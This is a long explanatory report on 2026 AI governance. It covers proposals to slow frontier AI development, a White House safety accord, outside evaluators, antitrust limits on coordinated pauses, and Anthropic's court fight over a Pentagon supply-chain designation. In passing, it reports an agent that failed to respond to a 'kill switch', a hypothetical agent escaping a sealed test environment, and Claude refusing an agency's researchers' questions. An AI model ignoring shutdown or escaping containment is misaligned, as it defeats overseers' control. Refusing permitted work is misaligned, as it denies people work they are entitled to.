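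Altman agreed the same day. He said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also supported the proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. None of the three offered a date or a limit.

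Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. On this view, each company can hold back its own unsafe products without an agreement. That may be enough when the danger is obvious and the delay is short, but it does not help a company that wants to test for longer and expects to lose customers to competitors that test less.

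The companies also needed help from a government that did not want a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said "We can't pause", because China would not, a few days before Amodei's essay. Trump rejected the proposal too. Amodei's second step depended on permission from Washington, so the government's refusal was a greater obstacle than Zuckerberg's.

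### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six company leaders signed an agreement at the White House. The six were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Brockman of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Huang had called the fears behind Amodei's essay a "distraction" and that Trump had dismissed them as hoaxes.

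The agreement is easy to mistake for two because it has two names. The White House called it the Accord on Super Intelligence, but the signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The long extracts in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* contain the same four layers of control that other reports attribute to the accord.

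Under the agreement, each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It must also make sure its models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

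These controls might catch another Hugging Face attack earlier, because someone would be responsible for reporting alarms to the board. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models, or sets a level of danger at which it must stop. Amodei's essay was about pace, but the accord adopted mainly its part about evaluators.

The accord created no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. Trump called it morally binding. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce it, because the commission can act against companies that break public promises. This could work if a company promised an audit and held none. It would be much harder if the company held a weak audit, since the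 accord does not define a good one. The commission would also have to want to bring the case. The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, complains that the document leaves unclear when the government may intervene and with what powers.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set the first deadlines. Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the January date. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that any penalty for missing them is unknown. Several of the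 same companies had just signed another set of principles, negotiated after a meeting with King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. It is also unclear whether those principles are binding.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators has produced more than the rest of his plan. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover.

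Anthropic and OpenAI both at first sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the negotiations went on, but it has not given every evaluator the same terms as METR. It is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic also chooses the evaluators. thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the original commitment has not fully held in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

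This arrangement is useful for a joint slowdown because it lets somebody outside the company see what it is training. METR could in principle confirm that Anthropic had stopped a training run, which would reassure OpenAI. To reassure Anthropic in return, OpenAI would need evaluators with the same access.

### Who has slowed down

Several companies delayed work in 2026, but no public evidence links any of these delays to the accord. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the attack on Hugging Face. In late September it paused testing after an agent failed to respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results. Each time, OpenAI was responding to a problem with its own models. A company can pause for this reason without trusting its competitors, and it normally resumes once it has dealt with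 the problem. Its competitors keep working in the meantime, so they benefit from the delay even if their own models have the same weakness.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next Claude from November to January. Pretraining is the longest stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Staff moved to security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security issues in internal systems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the abilities of later ones. Safety research is exempt from the wait.

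Amodei presented these measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as first steps towards his own proposals for legislation. They go beyond both the accord and what Anthropic had promised in September, and they show that a leading company can withstand a modest delay by itself. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's price is poor evidence of how investors would react to a long delay.

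Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to a large part of the lead it could hope to have. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and reactions, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic may extend the delay in January if it is dissatisfied with its progress, but it is free to end the delay, and other companies have no duty to match it.

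### Designing a pause that would hold

In 2023, AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing. In Felstead's summary, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and find ways to make it safe. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds agreed in advance.

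Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B when its newest model fails a test, and a remedy takes five months. If A pauses alone, B reaches the same capability after three months and is two months ahead by the time A starts again. Under the scheme, B also has to stop once its model becomes similar, after three months. Both then wait two more months, share the remedy and resume at the same level, so A loses its lead but B does not overtake it.

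A might still refuse to sign, since it would rather keep its three-month lead. The agreement could protect that lead by stopping B immediately, but then B would have to halt work on a model that had not failed any test. The definition of "similar" therefore determines which companies the pause disadvantages, and companies would bargain hard over it. Similarity is also difficult to verify, because two models can have similar abilities but quite different designs, and Anthropic does not share its models' architecture with METR.

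The trigger for a slowdown has to be measurable, or each company will judge that its own model has narrowly passed. One hypothetical trigger is an agent escaping from a sealed test environment in more than one of a hundred attempts. Someone without a stake in the release date should run the test and declare the result. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own staff made that judgement and let the evaluation continue. A company that would lose its lead by failing also has a reason to test less rigorously. According to the Anthropic institute's essay, a credible pause must also specify what ends it and who settles disagreements.

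Antitrust law is another obstacle in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. A coordinated pause would take the form of an agreement among competitors to stop making and selling something. Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of a pause.

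| Version of the scheme | What makes a company pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | A commitment to its competitors | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that all of them use | Lower, but the contracts together still restrain competition |
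| Statute | A legal duty | Largely disappears |

Commitments, notification, inspection and penalties would make a voluntary pause effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement, so the safest version of the pause is also the least likely to last. Companies could argue that the pause was necessary for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside the market. Companies would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to. New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would reduce the legal uncertainty, and a law requiring the pause would remove almost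 all of it.

Amodei's November proposal relies on legislation and needs no test of dangerous capabilities. Congress would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Checking whether the wait has ended is easier than agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. But inspectors would still have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted safety work, which is difficult because the same experiment can serve both purposes.

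An American law would bind an American company that refused to cooperate, but not a Chinese one. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which limits how much time American companies can gain by slowing down alone. If they are nine months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers continue as before, the Chinese developers will catch up in eighteen months. The American companies will make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so they will have gained nine months and lost their whole lead. Slowing down further would end the lead sooner without gaining more time.

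Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, which is more than this calculation allows in most cases. The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese developers partly copy American models, a slowdown in the United States would also slow them, and thezvi doubts they would push the frontier much further after catching up. Otherwise, gaining a year or two would require an agreement with China or measures that hold it back. Amodei favours seeking cooperation on safety while keeping the export controls on chips.

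### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Many critics suspected that a slower pace would mostly benefit the companies already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is likely to end badly and accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he does not think the industry should set its own pace. Freedom Bunker relays a broader objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He expects large companies with large legal teams to write the rules and shut others out, and he thinks Amodei pays too little attention to controlling the officials who would enforce the rules.

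Smaller developers were already unhappy that the rules for frontier models remained private, although the largest companies had met White House officials in early August to discuss them, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). A speed limit that slows everyone equally would also tend to keep the current leaders ahead. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, doubted the companies' sincerity. He wrote on X that technology companies often say one thing and pay their lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in Massachusetts and other states.

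The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that Amodei's waiting period would apply to companies that train frontier models and would barely affect start-ups that build products on other companies' models. He also wrote in November that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield companies from liability for harm. An established company looking for protection would normally want the opposite on both points. This makes simple self-interest a less convincing explanation, though a company catching up with the leaders would still face the waiting period just as it reached them.

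The objection is stronger against the accord, because the companies choose their own auditors and meet to write their own standards, and no public body has to approve the result. Felstead wants antitrust law to permit safety agreements, but only through a narrow exception with conditions that stop companies from using it to cover ordinary collusion.

Concern about racing also extends beyond the leading companies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used a three-round Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Assuming organisations carried on as usual, the experts rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe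 systems, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only dangerous capabilities scored as high. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6%).

These figures summarise the experts' opinions and do not measure how often such events happen. "Catastrophe" covered a wide range of outcomes, including more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion and severe damage to democracy, so two experts could give the same number while imagining different events. The categories also overlap, since an unsafe model released too early could count under competition or dangerous capabilities. The ratings did not test whether any particular agreement between companies would work. When the experts assumed that organisations adopted practical safeguards, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5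 and 10%, while those for dangerous capabilities and concentration of power stayed above 10%.

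## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic limits what its customers may do with its models, and in early 2026 it refused to remove two of those limits for the US military. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down that decision and another had upheld a nearly identical one.

### Two uses of Claude

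American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use allowed some things the public's did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

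In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil. The department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a clause allowing any lawful use into every contract for AI services.

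The department denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, it could have accepted both limits without changing its plans. But some mass surveillance is lawful. Agencies have bought location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine such records into a profile of almost everyone in a city. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit this until Congress or a court prohibited it. Anthropic similarly argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough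 to use in autonomous weapons, where mistakes could kill people.

The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier should not set military policy. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no say over Anthropic's terms of service. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If an attack left only minutes to respond, people could die because of the delay. Thayer (2026) makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on.

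Anthropic's best argument is that a supplier may choose what it sells, particularly when it knows the conditions under which its product fails. A manufacturer whose valve cracks under high pressure can refuse to sell it for use in submarines. Amodei acknowledged that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

Both arguments can be right, since the department can insist on unrestricted tools and buy them elsewhere while Anthropic keeps its limits and loses the business. The courts had to decide a question that neither argument settles, which is what the government may do to a supplier that has refused.

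### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from early December to early March, while the two sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news coverage quoted Hegseth as saying that his department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

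On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone who worked with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department could not do without it. Accepting the terms would not have made Claude harder to tamper with, so the ultimatum looks more like a negotiating tactic than a response to a fear of sabotage.

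Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth directed his department to designate the company. He also announced that no business dealing with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The department completed the paperwork on 3 March.

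The dispute had escalated from bargaining to coercion. It was also partly an override, because Congress requires the secretary to complete certain steps before designating a supplier, and Hegseth announced the designation before his staff had taken them.

On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal. In a memo dated two days earlier, which justified the designation, Michael had called Anthropic a "hostile party". Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, concluded that officials had been pursuing a contract and a public punishment at the same time. Michael's role in both suggests that they were not the work of two opposing factions.

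### What the designation does

The department relied on two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant faults in military computer systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The secretary can exclude a supplier that poses this risk from work on such systems, whether as a contractor or subcontractor.

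The government must normally give a contractor notice and a chance to respond before barring it. The 2010 law omits this protection, presumably because most saboteurs would be foreigners without a constitutional right to it. Instead, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to congressional committees.

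The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

Hegseth's announcement went further than the 2010 law allowed. The law would let him make an aircraft manufacturer remove Claude from a targeting system, but not stop the manufacturer's accountants from using Claude to prepare invoices. The announcement prohibited both uses. Government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory authority for such a broad ban.

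Anthropic was an unusual target for either law. The department's instructions from 2012 describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Anthropic, an American company, had passed the department's security vetting and stated its objections openly. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* says that a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers may now be available against domestic companies whose restrictions hinder the government.

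### Two cases and two results

Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in separate courts, one for each law.

| | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspends the designation | 8 April: three judges refuse to suspend it |
| Final ruling | 27 August: Lin blocks it permanently | 25 September: the judges uphold it, 2–1 |
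| Position in November 2026 | Blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In March Lin called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reports. Her order also suspended Trump's directive. In April, when the United States was at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit judges compared the harm each side would suffer while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes them as weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI in wartime. They did agree to decide the case quickly.

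In a 59-page ruling on 27 August, Lin found against the government on three main grounds, the first of which was unlawful retaliation for speech. In the four-page memo that contained the government's whole explanation, Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the department praised the company and gave it clearances. This history is weaker evidence of retaliation than the memo's wording, because the department had only recently begun to demand that Anthropic remove the restrictions.

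Her second ground was that Anthropic had received no notice or chance to respond before the government punished it. A reply could have corrected a serious mistake in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. A model does not change once the department has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it there. A new version has to pass the department's tests before it replaces the old one. The government abandoned Michael's claim during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model.

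Lin's third ground was that the designation broke the 2010 law itself. She read the law as aimed at covert sabotage by adversaries rather than open disagreement over a contract. Hegseth had also declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The obvious alternative was to use ordinary procurement rules to stop buying Claude.

According to the government-technology news site MeriTalk, Lin permanently blocked the designation and also ruled against eight other agencies that had stopped using Anthropic's products. But her order left the department free to choose its suppliers. She refused to delay the order by seven days.

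A week later Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. This was accurate if he meant the designation under the 2018 law, which Lin's order did not cover, but it sounded like defiance of the court. Few readers could have known that there were two designations, and a contractor might easily have concluded that Lin's ruling had changed nothing.

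### Why the appeals court disagreed

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The majority relied partly on the words "any person", which it took to mean that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the supporting evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had reportedly claimed a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a battle. Judge Karen LeCraft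 Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as requiring malicious intent, like the 2010 one.

The same two incidents look less alarming in Lin's account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the public version of Claude rather than the government one, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The question about the military operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive speaking to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Still, training can lead a model to refuse requests even when the developer has no access to the model. A military can legitimately worry about this, but thorough testing or a change of supplier would address the concern without a designation.

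Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is concerned about how far the majority's reasoning extends. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off access over unpaid bills would also count as a supply-chain risk.

The two courts can both be right about the laws, because the laws are worded differently. Their findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the majority in Washington found "no causal connection" between the criticism and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed negotiation. The timing fits both explanations, since Amodei refused and criticised the government publicly in the same statement. Anthropic had argued for AI regulation for years without being punished, which supports the majority's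 explanation. But if press coverage did not matter, it is unclear why the memo discusses it at length.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the D.C. Circuit to grant this one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also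 improve Anthropic's chances.

### What the dispute cost

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted it with worries, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic made these forecasts while seeking a court order, and the order it won in March blocked most of the measures. The narrower exclusion under the 2018 law has applied since March, but Anthropic still grew fast enough to sell shares to the public in November. A large developer can therefore probably absorb the loss from that exclusion, though a smaller company that depended on military contracts might have had to give in.

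The dispute forced the Pentagon to replace a system it was using in a war. The military relied on Claude to help select targets in Iran, mostly through software made by the defence contractor Palantir. Claude enabled strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Washington Examiner. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, with minimal disruption. In May he had complained that the department had depended on a single AI vendor for its classified systems, and promised "never again", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Using several vendors is sensible in any case, but it will also make any single company's refusal matter less.

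Military contractors have to find out where their products contain Claude. Those whose contracts include the 2018 law's restrictions may have to report its use and remove it if the department tells them to. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear whether this extends to office work unrelated to a government contract. One person in the industry told reporters in April that companies also feared losing work over their past public stances rather than poor performance.

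OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the measures against Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge*. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

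One developer's refusal does very little to limit military AI if its competitors will take the work. OpenAI and Google could have put far more pressure on the department by refusing too, but a joint refusal to supply a customer would have raised antitrust problems much like those of a joint pause. If the department applies Hegseth's January order consistently, only Congress, the courts and the department's own policies will limit military AI. A future secretary could change those policies without asking any supplier. Anthropic's clauses were a modest safeguard because the company could not check whether anyone obeyed them, but an official who ignored them would at least have been breaking a contract.

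### Penalties without published standards

Anthropic could fight the designation because the government had to cite a law and disclose its reasons. Officials can also pressure an AI company in ways that are harder to contest. The Cato Institute says that earlier in 2026 the administration imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, on a leading AI company "with little to no justification". Under such controls, a developer that could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones could have to withdraw its model even in the United States.

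The Cato Institute does not name the company, but Washington Technology, writing about Anthropic's case, also mentions "further export controls on newer models" after the supply-chain designation. Both accounts probably describe the June suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, although neither mentions Fable 5 or explains how the restriction ended. The restriction did not keep Anthropic's models off the market for long, as a successor, Fable 5.2, led an independent ranking in November.

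Michael, who is also vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". The Cato Institute suggests that this may be jawboning, in which officials use threats to obtain what they have no clear power to order. A company would make a "voluntary" commitment because it feared a penalty that nobody had defined. The government has not published a threshold for sufficient cooperation, and no particular agency is responsible for deciding whether a company has met it. The institute adds that a company cannot challenge a decision in court if the government never has to give its reasons. This is slightly overstated, since a company could still claim that officials had violated its constitutional rights. But the main US export-control law exempts most such decisions from the ordinary judicial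 review of agency action that helped Anthropic in California.

In Anthropic's case, the government argued that it had acted over a contract term it considered essential, and that the president and the defence secretary must judge risks to national security. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this. The administration also describes its agreements with AI companies as voluntary and says it does not want to vet every model before release. Discretion is useful when capabilities change within months, because written thresholds can quickly go out of date. But the government could revise its standards often and still let companies find out what the current ones are.

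The White House accord is weaker evidence of coercion than its timing suggests. Amodei signed it four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, while the company was still under designation, but he had called for outside evaluators more than two weeks earlier, so the accord mostly committed him to something he already wanted. The February ultimatum is a much clearer case, because Hegseth threatened specific penalties if Anthropic did not meet a specific demand, and Anthropic refused. Companies that give in to such threats have little reason to publicise them, so it is hard to tell how common the threats are.

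Commitments obtained this way are also likely to be unstable. A company that agrees out of fear has a reason to stop complying when the official who threatened it leaves office, and the next administration can use the same undefined powers to demand something different. Fear may also discourage companies from reporting problems the government would rather not hear about.

When Lin heard the case in July, she asked the government's lawyer whether it would violate the First Amendment to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not give a yes-or-no answer. Lin wrote in her ruling that the Constitution had already settled the matter.

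## Divisions inside the United States government over AI

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was meeting Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to discuss how the government should handle advanced AI, while the Pentagon was still excluding the company as a supply-chain risk. Such disagreements within the administration delayed federal policy for much of the year and at one point reversed it within hours. They also left the states to write most of the binding safety rules for frontier developers, even as the White House tried to stop them.

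### Three camps in the White House

The immediate cause of the argument was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in spring 2026. Nerozzi and Cai's Politico report, *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction*, described three camps that drew different conclusions from the model. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) relays more detail.

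Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael, the "AI hawks", wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos to keep them from China. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily let the government see new models before release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's chief AI adviser, or "czar", until March, and in May he was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He wanted as little regulation as possible. Fortune (2026) describes him as an "accelerationist" who thinks any federal regulation would hold American companies back in a race with China.

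By October the camps looked different. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that Wiles and Bessent still encouraged some oversight, but placed Michael with Sacks among those wary of new rules or a slowdown. Michael may not have changed his mind, since an official can want both to keep American models out of Chinese hands and to have American companies build them as fast as possible. His demands over the winter that Anthropic drop its limits on military use fit both positions. The camps were divided over who should have access to a model as well as how much to regulate its developer, so people who agreed on one question could disagree on the other.

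Officials who agreed on policy could still fight over jurisdiction. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was on the same side as Wiles and Bessent in May. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that by mid-June he thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough.

Most of this information comes from anonymous officials, and officials who brief reporters about a feud usually belong to one side of it. The White House insisted throughout that the president's team was working closely together. The dates and texts of the administration's decisions are better evidence, and they show that its policy kept changing.

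### An order scrapped and revived

For several weeks after Mythos appeared, the government did very little. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, who runs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying a process for future models "just like an FDA drug". Wiles and Sacks played this down, and Hassett soon said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models, announced new testing agreements with AI companies. Days later, its staff were ordered to take the announcement page down, with no explanation. Officials were also fighting over whether Commerce or the national security agencies should be responsible for testing.

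Cairncross's office, meanwhile, was drafting an executive order with help from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The office's lawyers asked the companies to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the draft skipped the usual review by other departments, which is slow but brings out objections early. The decisive objection came on 21 May, hours before Trump was due to sign. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported that Trump postponed the order after hearing from Sacks.

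Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose voluntary testing, so secrecy was not the whole problem. Fortune, citing Politico, reports that he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice. This fear was reasonable, because a company that skipped the review might expect to lose contracts or to be treated as Anthropic had been, and so would wait for government approval that no law required.

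Wired's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* reports that Wiles took charge of an effort to revive the order. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Wiles, Bessent and Sacks met on 1 June, and Trump signed the order the next day.

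Sacks got the review window cut from 90 days in the scrapped version to 30. He also secured agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He and Ryan Baasch, an ally at the National Economic Council, pushed for a clause stating that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing. Axios calls the result a narrowed order, but the signed text is nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) on the legal site Lawfare. Sacks therefore delayed the order by twelve days and changed a few of its terms. The shorter window is still a real concession, since a 90-day wait could use up most of a developer's lead.

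The president was entitled to sign the order or not, and nobody overrode him. The policy was unstable because an adviser who ran no department could undo weeks of work by the officials responsible for it, and Wiles's group could then undo most of what the adviser had done. A company planning a release in late May would have had three different answers in a fortnight about whether a federal review was coming.

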